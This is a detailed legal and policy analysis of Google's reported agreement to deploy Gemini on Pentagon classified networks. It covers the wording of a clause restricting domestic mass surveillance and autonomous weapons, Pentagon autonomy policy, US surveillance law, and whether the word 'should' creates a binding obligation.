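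Google and the Pentagon have both confirmed that the agreement exists. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg about it on April 28, and the Pentagon formally announced it on May 1. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Google among eight companies whose technology the Pentagon will put on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The others are SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks are at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 7 is apparently the Pentagon's label for more sensitive classified systems.

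The Pentagon's announcement used one phrase, "lawful operational use", for all eight companies and gave no terms specific to any of them. It did not mention surveillance, autonomous weapons or human oversight. The phrase is probably a summary and not a quotation, since it matches neither version of Google's permission. The announcement therefore corroborates the lawful-use standard but not the restriction clause, which still rests on The Information's source.

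In her July 6 letter, Warren asked Hegseth to provide by July 20 the full terms agreed with each of the eight companies, "including any modifications proposed during the negotiation processes". She wrote that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond the permission for lawful operational use, despite her request in March. A complete answer would include the wording that Google proposed, and so would supply the missing verb.

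Warren also asked whether the terms were identical for all eight companies, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it had offered Anthropic. She asked what safeguards the contracts contained on domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and whether they allowed "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". She requested unclassified answers as far as practicable. Her letter is good evidence that the Pentagon had disclosed little by early July, at least to her, but it contains no independent information about Google's clauses.

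### The released contract documents

The Intercept's freedom-of-information suit could also produce the text, though there is no sign that the government has released Google's classified amendment since September. The government has released documents from Google's July 2025 contract, which Biddle describes.

In these documents Google is an adviser to the Pentagon as well as a supplier. It agreed to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI", to brief officials on "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and to lead seminars on responsible AI. The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and threats to guide how they develop their technology. All four contracts provide for refining models in areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

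Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that the contracts cast "some doubt on the supposed contractual limits" that AI companies have claimed. She pointed out that companies had signed up to build "autonomous systems" for the military well before they spoke of firm red lines on autonomous weapons. The phrase "autonomous systems" is too broad to prove that Google agreed to work on weapons, since it could equally describe a supply vehicle or a program that defends a network. Google had still accepted work close to the subject of the restriction clause nine months before signing it.

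The documents are much less helpful on permitted use. Biddle quotes nothing from Google's contract about what the Pentagon may or may not do with Gemini. None of the released Google documents has a "System Oversight" section like OpenAI's, but this is weak evidence about the April agreement because OpenAI's section appears in its amendment covering classified networks, and Google's equivalent amendment is still missing.

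Even releasing the agreement might not settle its wording. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a dispute over an OpenAI document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document was not final. OpenAI said it had rejected the language and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

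Readers could make the same mistake with Google's records. If the government releases a version of the April agreement with "shall not" in it, readers will need to know whether it is the signed version or an earlier draft. A draft could reveal more than the final contract about what Google first wanted. The government is also likely to redact the records heavily, given how much of OpenAI's classified amendment it blacked out.

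### Which contract Google amended

Google has confirmed that the April agreement amends an existing contract, but accounts differ on which one. eWeek identifies it as the July 2025 contract. The Decoder, citing a Google Public Sector spokesperson, describes the April deal as an extension of an agreement "from November". Bloomberg does not date the original contract, and neither does The Jerusalem Post, which relayed what Google told The Information.

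That matches the date of the agreement, relayed by DIGITIMES Asia, that opened Google's models to unclassified military use. HigherGov's copy of the federal record for the July contract was last modified in August 2025, so it cannot show whether the two are connected.

The simplest explanation is that the November agreement was itself an amendment to the July contract. If so, both dates are correct, and Google extended the contract first to unclassified use and then, in April, to classified use. The Intercept reports a similar sequence for OpenAI, which signed a document with the Pentagon in early February expanding its July 2025 contract, then agreed on another update for classified networks on February 27. Biddle treats the classified deals with Google, OpenAI and xAI as follow-ups to the work that began in July.

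No source directly links Google's November agreement to its July contract, so the two could be separate. The July contract was an other transaction agreement. If the November agreement was instead an ordinary federal procurement contract, and Google amended it in April, the Contract Disputes Act could give Google a standard way to bring a claim against the government.

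## Which uses the two restrictions cover

The restriction clause lists two uses and one condition in a single sentence. No definition of either use has been reported, so outsiders have to judge what the clause covers from the ordinary meaning of its words, Pentagon policy, and the language OpenAI has published from its own contract.

### Whether supervised surveillance is restricted

The clause, as The Jerusalem Post quotes it, lists domestic mass surveillance, then autonomous weapons, and ends with "without appropriate human oversight and control". If that ending qualifies only autonomous weapons, the Pentagon should not use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance at all. If it qualifies both uses, the restriction does not cover domestic mass surveillance that has appropriate human oversight and control.

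Almost every intelligence programme has some supervision. Analysts review what the software flags, and lawyers and inspectors general check on the analysts. If that supervision is enough to satisfy the clause, the clause restricts only surveillance with almost no supervision, which the Pentagon has little reason to want.

American courts have a rule of thumb for each reading. The "last antecedent" rule normally applies a limiting phrase only to the words just before it. The Supreme Court followed it in Lockhart v. United States (2016), holding that "involving a minor or ward" limited only the last of three offences in a statute. The "series-qualifier" canon applies a phrase at the end of a parallel list to the whole list. The Court read a statute on automated phone calls that way in Facebook v. Duguid (2021), and noted that a comma before the final phrase suggests that it applies to every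 item. Google's clause, as quoted, has no comma there, which slightly favours the weapons-only reading.

The rest of the grammar suggests instead that "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies to both items in the list. The phrase most naturally describes how somebody uses the AI, and "used for" governs both items. Workshop staff who are told not to use a saw for metal or stone without eye protection will wear goggles for both.

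Google's public statement uses the same word order, so it is ambiguous in the same way. Google could have removed the ambiguity by naming weapons before surveillance. Axios summarised Google's and OpenAI's shared position as "no AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance", which leaves out the condition.

The context favours reading the human-oversight condition as applying only to weapons. Human oversight is a standard topic in weapons policy, whereas critics of mass surveillance rarely object to a lack of it. Google also appealed to a consensus with other companies, and OpenAI's published terms bar intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", with no exception for surveillance that a human oversees. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay by a former CIA lawyer, reproduces those terms.

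The wording favours applying the condition to both uses, and Google's statements are compatible with that reading. Google may well have meant to oppose mass surveillance outright, but a Pentagon lawyer could reasonably argue that the sentence does not restrict supervised surveillance.

### What counts as domestic mass surveillance

An intelligence agency is more likely to use Gemini to analyse information than to gather it. The model would search, translate, summarise and connect data the agency already holds. If "surveillance" meant only collection, the restriction would not cover most of what Gemini could do.

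Under DoD Manual 5240.01, the 2016 manual on defence intelligence activities, an agency has collected information once it receives it, and separate rules govern what it may then keep and share. By that definition, an official could say that running Gemini over a database the agency already holds collects nothing. However, the clause concerns what the AI is "used for", and an analyst who has Gemini sort a country's phone records to see who met whom is using it for surveillance in the ordinary sense. OpenAI and the Pentagon addressed this point directly by adding language that covers the "procurement or use" of commercially acquired personal information. Nobody has reported similar wording in Google's agreement.

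The word "mass" clearly covers a search of everybody and clearly doesn't cover a search aimed at one suspect, but AI makes the cases in between more common. The Pentagon could ask Gemini to compile a separate file on each of 100,000 people, with a stated reason for every one. Each search would be targeted, but together they would cover as many people as live in a small city. An analyst could also run millions of people's records through the model to find a single spy. In her July letter, Warren asked the Pentagon about both analysing bulk datasets that contain Americans' data and using AI to pick individual Americans for surveillance.

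"Domestic" could refer to where people are or to their legal status. US surveillance law mostly uses status. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a "U.S. person" is a citizen, a permanent resident, or a member of a few other categories. Undocumented immigrants and foreigners on temporary visas are not US persons, even while in the United States. The former CIA lawyer criticises OpenAI's terms because "U.S. persons and nationals" leaves out both groups.

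Google's wording may be better on this point, because "domestic" ordinarily means inside the country and so would cover everyone there, whatever their immigration status. The lawyer imagines the Pentagon using AI to combine commercial databases and drone footage into a profile of every undocumented immigrant in the country. That would seem to fall outside OpenAI's restriction and inside Google's. But a test based on location may not protect Americans abroad. Pentagon lawyers could also argue that "domestic surveillance" is established shorthand for surveillance of US persons, and Google could not easily prove them wrong without a definition.

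### Bought data, incidental collection and public posts

Phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), describes this trade and notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, has bought smartphone location data.

The government treats these purchases as lawful. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The case was about compelling a company to hand over records, not buying them, and the Court said it was not considering collection for foreign affairs or national security. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read Carpenter as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence.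 The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying such data, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

Toh and Ayoub argue that much of this data may include information about US persons that the Constitution and statutes should protect, including by requiring a warrant. The Supreme Court has not decided whether those protections apply to purchased data, so the Pentagon can keep treating the purchases as lawful.

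Whether the restriction clause applies depends on the search. If Gemini looked up one foreign officer's phone, that would not be domestic mass surveillance, even if the dataset also held millions of American phones. If it searched every phone in the country for suspicious movements, that clearly would be. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that it kept US location data separate and that staff needed special permission to search it, which it had granted five times in two and a half years. If the oversight condition applies to surveillance, a procedure like that might exempt even a nationwide search from the restriction.

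Incidental collection happens when an agency targets one person and picks up the communications of others who are in touch with them. Warren uses the term for Americans' data in commercial datasets, but it more often refers to collection under Section 702 of FISA. That law allows agencies, including the Pentagon's National Security Agency, to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, but forbids them to target Americans or anyone in the United States. If an American writes to a target, the agency may still obtain the message, and it may later search its database for that American under procedures approved by a special court.

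Congress considered requiring a warrant for those later searches when it renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024, but the House rejected the requirement on a tied vote, 212 to 212. The programme expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. Under the 2024 law, a search that follows the approved procedures does not generally need a warrant, though the constitutionality of such searches remains in dispute. A federal judge in New York later held, in United States v. Hasbajrami, that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching such data without a warrant, but that ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

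The original interception targets a foreigner abroad, so it is hard to describe as domestic surveillance. The later search is less clear-cut. An officer who asked Gemini to summarise one American's messages would be conducting domestic surveillance, but not mass surveillance. Asking it to read every American's messages in the database and pick out the suspicious ones would be both domestic and mass surveillance.

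The former CIA lawyer adds that Pentagon intelligence units outside the National Security Agency follow procedures that no court reviews. The lawyer suggests that the Pentagon could therefore reduce judicial scrutiny of an AI system by having Army intelligence run it. The restriction clause doesn't distinguish between parts of the Pentagon, so it would apply to Army intelligence too.

Public posts have the least legal protection. The Fourth Amendment generally does not cover what people knowingly expose to the public, and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, allows agencies to collect publicly available information. However, the Privacy Act of 1974 bars agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person concerned authorises it or the record is pertinent to authorised law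 enforcement.

The military already uses such tools. Toh and Ayoub report that the Coast Guard bought software that gathers and analyses social media feeds. The Coast Guard is a branch of the armed forces but is normally part of the Department of Homeland Security, so its purchase is not strictly an example of Pentagon practice. Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google left in 2018, has expanded from drone and satellite images to data including phone locations and social media analysis. Toh and Ayoub do not describe Maven being used to watch people inside the United States.

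If Gemini built a profile of everyone who had posted in support of a protest, most people would call that mass surveillance. The Pentagon might answer that reading public posts is research. That would be a good argument for summarizing public opinion on a subject, but a poor one for compiling a file on each named person.

### Autonomous weapons in Pentagon policy

Even specialists disagree about the meaning of "autonomous weapons," the clause's other subject. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap. The Pentagon does have its own definitions, though, in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

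Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can watch and override still counts as autonomous if it can attack without the operator doing anything. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A guided missile that homes in on a ship chosen by the crew that fired it is semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it after launch.

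The Pentagon's main standard is that both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The primer adds that people must be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control it manually.

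The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version to reporters, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

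The restriction clause requires "oversight and control", while the directive requires "judgment". A commander who chooses the mission and then lets the weapon find its own targets could satisfy the directive, but it is more doubtful that such a commander has control. The ordinary meaning of the clause therefore sets a somewhat stricter standard than the Pentagon sets for itself, although "appropriate" qualifies "control" as well as "judgment", which may remove much of the difference.

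Other governments have also argued over these words. The Cove, a professional site for the Australian Army, reports that British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Google's clause shares the word "appropriate" with the more flexible British wording and "control" with the stricter wording of the 42 states.

### The 2026 revision

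President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), it gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as saying the update should "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned against a revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In a letter, Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm.

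No revised directive is known to be public, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, so members may learn of one before the public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to what the Pentagon means by "appropriate".

A revision of the Pentagon's directive could affect Google's agreement without new negotiation. If "appropriate human oversight and control" takes its meaning from Pentagon policy, the phrase will weaken whenever the policy does. OpenAI's published terms cite the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, so OpenAI could argue that later changes don't apply. The reported part of Google's clause doesn't mention the directive. Google could therefore argue that the clause sets an independent standard, but it would have to explain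 what that standard is.

Congress may define the standard itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists them: operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the bill still does not spell out what human judgment would look like. The draft does at least name things an inspector could check, unlike the directive's central phrase or Google's clause.

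### From recommendation to firing

A military attack involves several decisions, and software can make some of them while people make the rest. The table shows how the restriction clause applies to each decision.

| Step | What happens | Treatment in the restriction clause |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Software proposes or ranks possible targets | Not named; may count as part of selection |
| Selection | Somebody or something identifies a target "for engagement", in the directive's words | Named |
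| Approval | A person, or software, authorises the attack | Not named; the obvious point at which to exercise "control" |
| Firing | The weapon attacks | Covered if the weapon is autonomous |

Gemini is more likely to be used in the early steps than in firing, since it is a general-purpose model that officers would use over an ordinary computer network. Similar models already do this kind of work. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran for purposes including "target identification".

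Much therefore depends on the words "(including target selection)". They could refer only to target selection by an autonomous weapon, in which case the clause would not cover a list of targets that Gemini wrote for a human pilot. Or they could make target selection a separate use that the clause covers, whatever weapon is used. The broader reading seems better, although "including" normally introduces part of the thing just named, which supports the narrower one. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets by definition, so the words add nothing unless they extend the clause to software that picks targets for other weapons, which is also the use for which Gemini is best suited.

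It would also make the clause broader than Directive 3000.09, which does not apply to autonomous systems that are "not weapon systems". A program that writes target lists on a server might well fall outside it. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should close this gap by treating the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

### Interceptors, target lists and drones

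Missile defence is the easiest case to justify. A ship facing a dozen incoming missiles may have only seconds to respond, too little time for its crew to approve each shot. The crew instead switches the system on, watches it and stops it if something goes wrong. The directive classifies such a system as an autonomous weapon but exempts it from senior review when it defends a base or a crewed vessel against objects such as missiles and drones. Under Google's clause, the crew's supervision would very probably count as appropriate, so the Pentagon could use Gemini in the system without breaking the restriction.

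It is less clear whether the directive's exemption for "local defense" covers a national missile shield. Toh and Ayoub note that Congress has appropriated $25 billion for Golden Dome, a planned defence of US territory that will rely on AI to detect and counter missiles. A system covering the whole country may not qualify as local. However, its targets would still be missiles, and a mistake would be less likely to kill people than a mistaken strike on a building.

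The second case is a ranked target list. Suppose Gemini combines intelligence reports into a list of 50 buildings and an officer approves each one after looking at it for a few seconds. The officer has formally selected the targets, so under the directive a weapon that then struck only those buildings would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. The restriction clause would apply if "target selection" covers software that proposes targets, but the Pentagon could argue that the officer's approval is the required control.

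Whether the approval is real control depends on what the officer can find out in those seconds. Toh and Ayoub observe that commanders are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently, but may become too willing to defer to the software. An officer who accepts all 50 recommendations without opening the underlying reports supervises the software in name only. Neither the directive nor the reported text of the clause sets a minimum review time or requires the officer to see evidence against a target. This is probably the most important hard case for Google, because a language model could do the work today and a human approves every strike.

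The third case is a drone that chooses its own targets within an area a commander has approved. The commander might allow it to attack any tank in a certain valley for the next two hours. Under the directive, a type of tank is too general to count as a "specific target group", so the drone is selecting the targets rather than an operator. This makes it autonomous, and it would need senior approval. It could still meet the human judgment standard, since a person decided where, when and against what to use it.

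Under Google's clause, whether the drone stays in contact with its commander would matter most. If the commander can watch the drone and recall it, the Pentagon can fairly claim both oversight and control. If the drone loses contact and continues to attack, nobody is exercising either, except in the sense that somebody set limits beforehand. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon is investing heavily in unmanned systems that can keep striking after losing contact with their operators.

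A model can also work with drones without selecting targets. One entry in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, from which Google withdrew, planned to use OpenAI's model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for machines. If Gemini only translated an order to attack a particular vehicle, it would not have chosen the target. It would still be part of an autonomous weapon if the drones selected other targets on their own, and the clause doesn't make clear how closely Gemini would have to be connected to that selection for the clause to apply.

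### How much "appropriate" allows

Amos Toh, the Brennan Center lawyer who co-wrote the report on military AI, raised this problem with Google's clause when The Information published it. According to The Decoder, he said "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to be involved between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The Pentagon's own definitions support his reading. An operator-supervised weapon identifies a target and fires unless somebody stops it, and the directive treats such weapons as compatible with appropriate human judgment.

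There is a good argument for leaving the standard flexible. If the clause required a person to approve every shot, the Pentagon could not use Gemini in systems that defend crews against fast or numerous attacks, and people could die. Rules that seem stricter than they are can also do damage. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the directive before its 2023 revision, describes an army colonel developing counter-drone technology who believed that Pentagon policy forbade him to use autonomy that it expressly exempted.

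That argument justifies an exception for defensive systems, but Google's clause applies the same flexible word to every weapon. A shipboard gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts people in a town need different levels of human control, and the clause lets whoever decides what is "appropriate" set those levels. Google and the Pentagon could have required a person to approve any attack on people and exempted defence against missiles and drones by name, as the directive does when it exempts such defence from senior review. Toh's criticism is therefore stronger than the case for flexibility, at least for weapons used against people.

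### Lawful uses within the restriction

The April agreement permits any lawful government purpose, so unlawful uses are not permitted even without the restriction clause. The clause can make a difference only for lawful domestic mass surveillance, or for lawful uses that involve an autonomous weapon without appropriate oversight and control.

The law leaves room for many such uses because it sets few limits on either subject. Warren wrote to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, citing the Congressional Research Service, which says that US policy does not prohibit them. The former CIA lawyer notes that few statutes limit the weapons the military can use and that none of these concerns AI. On surveillance, the government can lawfully access purchased location data, incidentally collected messages and public posts in at least some circumstances.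 The lawyer also notes that courts have decided so few national security cases that many practices are only arguably illegal, and that such a practice does not clearly breach a contract limited to lawful purposes.

Despite its other faults, Google's clause is more useful here than OpenAI's published language on weapons. OpenAI's terms say that its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law or policy requires human control of a particular weapon, the restriction does not apply to it. The lawyer concludes that the paragraph achieves effectively nothing. NSPM-11's limit on surveillance is similar. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), it says AI must not enable "unauthorized surveillance", which does not restrict authorised surveillance at any scale.

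The reported text of Google's clause doesn't mention the law, so it would cover a nationwide search of purchased phone location data with nobody reviewing the results, even if every purchase was legal. It would also cover a drone that had passed the Pentagon's senior review but that nobody could monitor or recall. In both cases, the permission for lawful purposes would favour the Pentagon, and Google could base its objection only on the words "should not be used".

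## Whether "should not be used" binds the Pentagon

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the words "should not be used" would give Google no basis for a legal objection. In a post on X quoted by Transformer, he wrote that "should not" differs from "shall not" or "will not" and "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". According to The Decoder, he reads the wording as a signal that certain uses would be unwelcome, though they would not breach the contract.

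His argument has three steps:

1. In a contract, "should not" means something different from "shall not".
2. It expresses a wish or an expectation rather than a promise.
3. A party that acts against a wish or an expectation has broken no promise, so it has breached nothing.

Some of Google's researchers agree with Bullock. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who had campaigned against the deal, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reported. But Bullock was commenting on a few leaked sentences, and the rest of the agreement could strengthen or weaken them.

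### The two words in procurement rules

In *Part 2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, "shall" denotes the imperative, and "should" means "an expected course of action or policy" that contracting officials are to follow "unless inappropriate for a particular circumstance". The Trump administration has been rewriting the regulation, but the model text for the new version, as it appears in the Department of Energy's *Definitions of Words and Terms* (2026), repeats both definitions word for word.

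Advice to officials draws the same distinction. AcqNotes' *Work Statement Writing Guidelines Summary* (2014) reserves "shall" for required actions, such as a binding provision in a contractor's work requirements. The Department of Commerce's *Use of Permissive Language* (2023) recommends permissive wording when officials describe how they will evaluate bids, since there is "no reason for the Government to attempt to handcuff itself". That advice concerns competitions for contracts, not promises to a supplier, but it shows that procurement staff think about which word to use, so Bullock's first step is sound.

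His second step is less secure, because the regulation's "should" means that officials must ordinarily follow the expected course and need a reason to depart from it. The US Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract cases against the government, held the Army to roughly this standard in a case described in Law360's *How Claims Court Ruling May Alter High Dollar Procurements*. Under a Pentagon procurement rule, officials "should" normally hold discussions with bidders on purchases above $100 million. The Army skipped them, asserting that talks were unlikely to fix the losing company's proposal. The court found this bare assertion inadequate and wrote that treating "should" as optional would give the government "virtually plenary, 'may'-level discretion".

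This is the best authority against Bullock because a federal court applied "should" to the military itself. If the word had the same meaning in the restriction clause, the Pentagon would need a reason specific to the circumstances before using Gemini for domestic mass surveillance.

However, the company in that case was challenging a contract award, and the court could examine the Army's written record. No reported term of the April agreement requires the Pentagon to record its reasons or show them to Google. The Pentagon could also cite an urgent threat, and few judges would question that claim. Even on this stronger reading, Google would have very little chance of enforcing the Pentagon's duty.

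### Whether the rules reach Google's agreement

The Federal Acquisition Regulation defines these words for its own purposes. A standard clause incorporates those definitions into ordinary contracts. Other transaction agreements fall outside the regulation, so the definitions would apply to Google's only if the parties included them.

A court might consult the definitions anyway as evidence of what the parties meant, since both sides' lawyers probably knew how federal contracts use the two words. A judge could set that evidence aside if the rest of the agreement suggested something else.

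If Google amended an ordinary procurement contract instead of the $200 million agreement that eWeek identifies, that contract probably incorporated the definitions. Google would then have a better argument that "should" requires a reason for any departure.

The parties could also have defined "should" in the agreement. A clause in Law Insider's *Mandatory Requirements*, which the site found in seven contracts, makes "shall", "must" and "will" mandatory and treats "should" and "may" as "permissive in nature". Bullock would be right if the April agreement had a similar clause and wrong if it defined "should" as mandatory, though that would be an unusual way to draft a ban.

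Federal law would govern the dispute in either case. Wilmer & Lee's *Playing Your Cards at Interpreting Federal Government Contracts* cites the Supreme Court's rule that federal law alone determines the government's rights and obligations under its contracts. A judge in a case about Google's agreement could therefore find state court decisions about "should" persuasive but would not have to follow them.

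### How courts have read "should"

People often use "should" as a polite form of "must". ARMA Magazine's *Antiquated Policy Wording* gives the example "Passengers should pay their fare upon entering the bus", which means that they must pay. Courts recognize this use and usually decide what "should" means from the text around it.

In 1959 the North Dakota Supreme Court considered the word "should" in a dispute over $65 of groceries. A shop had supplied the food to families on welfare but sent its statement to the county late. Under the instructions on the county's form, the statement "should be completed and submitted" by the end of the month. Morris (1959), in *Magnuson v. County of Grand Forks*, wrote that "should" can express anything from persuasion to a command. He read it as persuasion on this form because other instructions used "must" and none took away the right to payment if the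 statement was late.

That reasoning would probably hurt Google. A Pentagon contract almost certainly uses "shall" somewhere, perhaps for payment or security, and a judge would ask why the drafters switched to "should" for surveillance and weapons. The Pentagon had also agreed to "shall not" with OpenAI less than two months earlier, so whichever side chose the weaker verb in April probably did so deliberately.

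GAO, which also hears complaints from companies that lose federal competitions, has treated "should" as mandatory in one decision and not in another. It cited both in *The Arora Group, Inc* (2001), a complaint about an Army competition to run two clinics. The Army had told bidders that they "shall comply" with its space standards, then wrote in answer to a question that they "should comply". GAO found the Army's documents ambiguous and upheld the complaint.

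In GAO's *B-292827.2*, a company whose product had failed a test argued that "may" and "should" made the test's standards optional. GAO read the solicitation as a whole and rejected the argument. The standards were pass/fail, so a bidder could not reasonably treat them as advice. No comparable consequence has been reported for uses that go against Google's restriction clause.

The government itself has argued that "should" is mandatory. In *U.S. v. Maria* (Trager, 1999), prosecutors argued that a note to the federal sentencing guidelines, under which certain prison terms "should be imposed to run consecutively", left the trial judge no choice. The appeals court disagreed and vacated the sentence. In another case about the same note, Judge Rendell also read it as not mandatory, but acknowledged that this put the court in an "apparent minority", since most appeals courts that had faced the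 question had apparently treated "should" as an order.

Those courts were interpreting instructions to judges, not an agreement between two parties, and the Pentagon could take a different position in a contract case. Still, the sentencing cases show that the word "should" doesn't by itself determine whether a provision is binding.

Courts have also treated weak words as binding in private contracts. Reed Smith's *use of may did not mean parties may choose to avoid arbitration* (2020) describes a Delaware case, involving Williams-Sonoma, in which the word "may" did not leave arbitration optional. But Delaware courts ordinarily resolve such doubts in favour of arbitration, and no similar policy would push a federal judge toward limits on the military's use of software.

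Even "shall" carries some risk. Adams Drafting's *Revisiting the "Shall" Wars* discusses a 2004 decision in which a federal court in California found that "shall", in an electricity agreement, could reasonably mean "should". Ken Adams, who writes about contract drafting, had found no other decision that read "shall" in a contract this way. The court's explanation still supports Bullock, because it treated "should" as the natural word for something that does not bind, calling it "precatory encouragement", meaning an expression of hope.

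Based on the reported text, Bullock is probably right that the Pentagon could use Gemini for either restricted purpose without breaching the contract. "Should" can be binding when the rest of a document supports that reading, but the other reported terms of the April agreement weaken it.

### "The parties agree"

Many accounts left out the opening of the restriction clause, which provides the best reply to Bullock. Reuters quotes it as "the parties agree that the AI System is not intended for". A company can write and change its usage policy alone, but here the Pentagon itself agreed to the statement. Courts also prefer not to read a clause in a way that makes it pointless, and Google had specifically asked for language on these two subjects.

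But two parties can agree that something is true without promising to act on it. Two neighbours might agree that a footbridge isn't meant for cars and shouldn't carry them. If one then drives across it, the other can't sue for a broken promise, because neither made one. "The parties agree" therefore helps Google only if the words after it are a promise, and that still depends on whether "should" creates one.

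Even if the clause doesn't forbid anything, the words "not intended for" may help protect Google from blame. Software companies often state that a product is not intended for nuclear plants or life-support machines, so that a customer who uses it there has trouble blaming them for an accident. If Gemini put a hospital on a target list and nobody checked the list, Google could point out that the Pentagon had agreed in writing that the system was not intended for unsupervised target selection.

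This reading explains why both sides might have accepted the sentence: Google would gain some protection from liability, and the Pentagon would give up no use it wanted. The reading is still a guess, because the agreement's liability terms have not been reported. If it is right, the sentence was written to protect Google more than the people the military might watch or attack.

The duty of good faith, which courts imply in every federal contract, would probably not help Google, because courts don't use it to create obligations that the parties left out of their express terms.

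### What the clause can do without binding anyone

Even if Google could never enforce the clause, it could cite the clause as a reason not to renew the contract. Refusing to renew would not require proof of a breach, and Google could say that the Pentagon had gone against a position both sides had signed. Google had no such clause to cite when it let the Project Maven contract lapse in 2018. The clause would make a second refusal easier to defend, though the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has made any refusal riskier.

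The clause also lets members of Congress ask whether the Pentagon has used Gemini for something it agreed Gemini should not be used for. This is a better question than whether the Pentagon is following the law, because it is more specific and officials will usually answer the legal question with yes. Officials could refuse to answer in public because the work is classified, but the intelligence and armed services committees can hear the answer in private.

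Journalists and Google's employees could use the wording in the same way. All of this depends on someone finding out how the Pentagon used Gemini, and Google itself might not find out.

### Reading the clause with the permission and the no-veto clause

The permission and the restriction clause can cover the same use, such as a nationwide search of bought location data. Under a familiar legal rule, a specific term prevails over a general one when the two conflict. The restriction clause is more specific, so this rule seems to favour Google.

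But the rule applies only if the terms conflict, and permission to do something does not conflict with advice against it, just as an adult may be allowed to smoke but advised not to. A judge could give effect to both terms by holding that the Pentagon is free to run the search, even though it agreed that Gemini should not be used that way. If the clause had used "shall not", the terms would conflict, and Google could argue that the restriction was an exception to the permission. The verb therefore affects which term prevails as well as whether there is a duty. Government contracts often include an order-of-precedence clause to settle such conflicts, but none has been reported here.

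Transformer interprets the no-veto clause and the restriction clause together to mean that Google has little if any ability to stop the uses its employees object to. That is a fair reading, but the no-veto clause by itself only denies Google the power to control or veto lawful operational decisions. It does not release the Pentagon from liability afterwards, so a supplier with a binding ban could still claim for breach without having a veto.

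The restriction clause probably creates no duty, so the no-veto clause takes few rights away from Google. It mainly rules out the argument that Google must have an implied power to enforce what the parties agreed. It would not stop Google from declining to renew, since that is a decision about Google's own business. But if Google cut off service in the middle of an operation, the Pentagon could argue that this was a veto in practice.

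The safety-settings clause also counts against reading the restriction as a ban. Bullock wrote that it "appears to obligate Google to remove any technical safeguards" that block a lawful purpose. If he is right, Google could have to help unblock a lawful use that the restriction clause covers, which would be strange if that clause banned the use. His reading may be too broad, since the duty to help adjust settings is known only in paraphrase.

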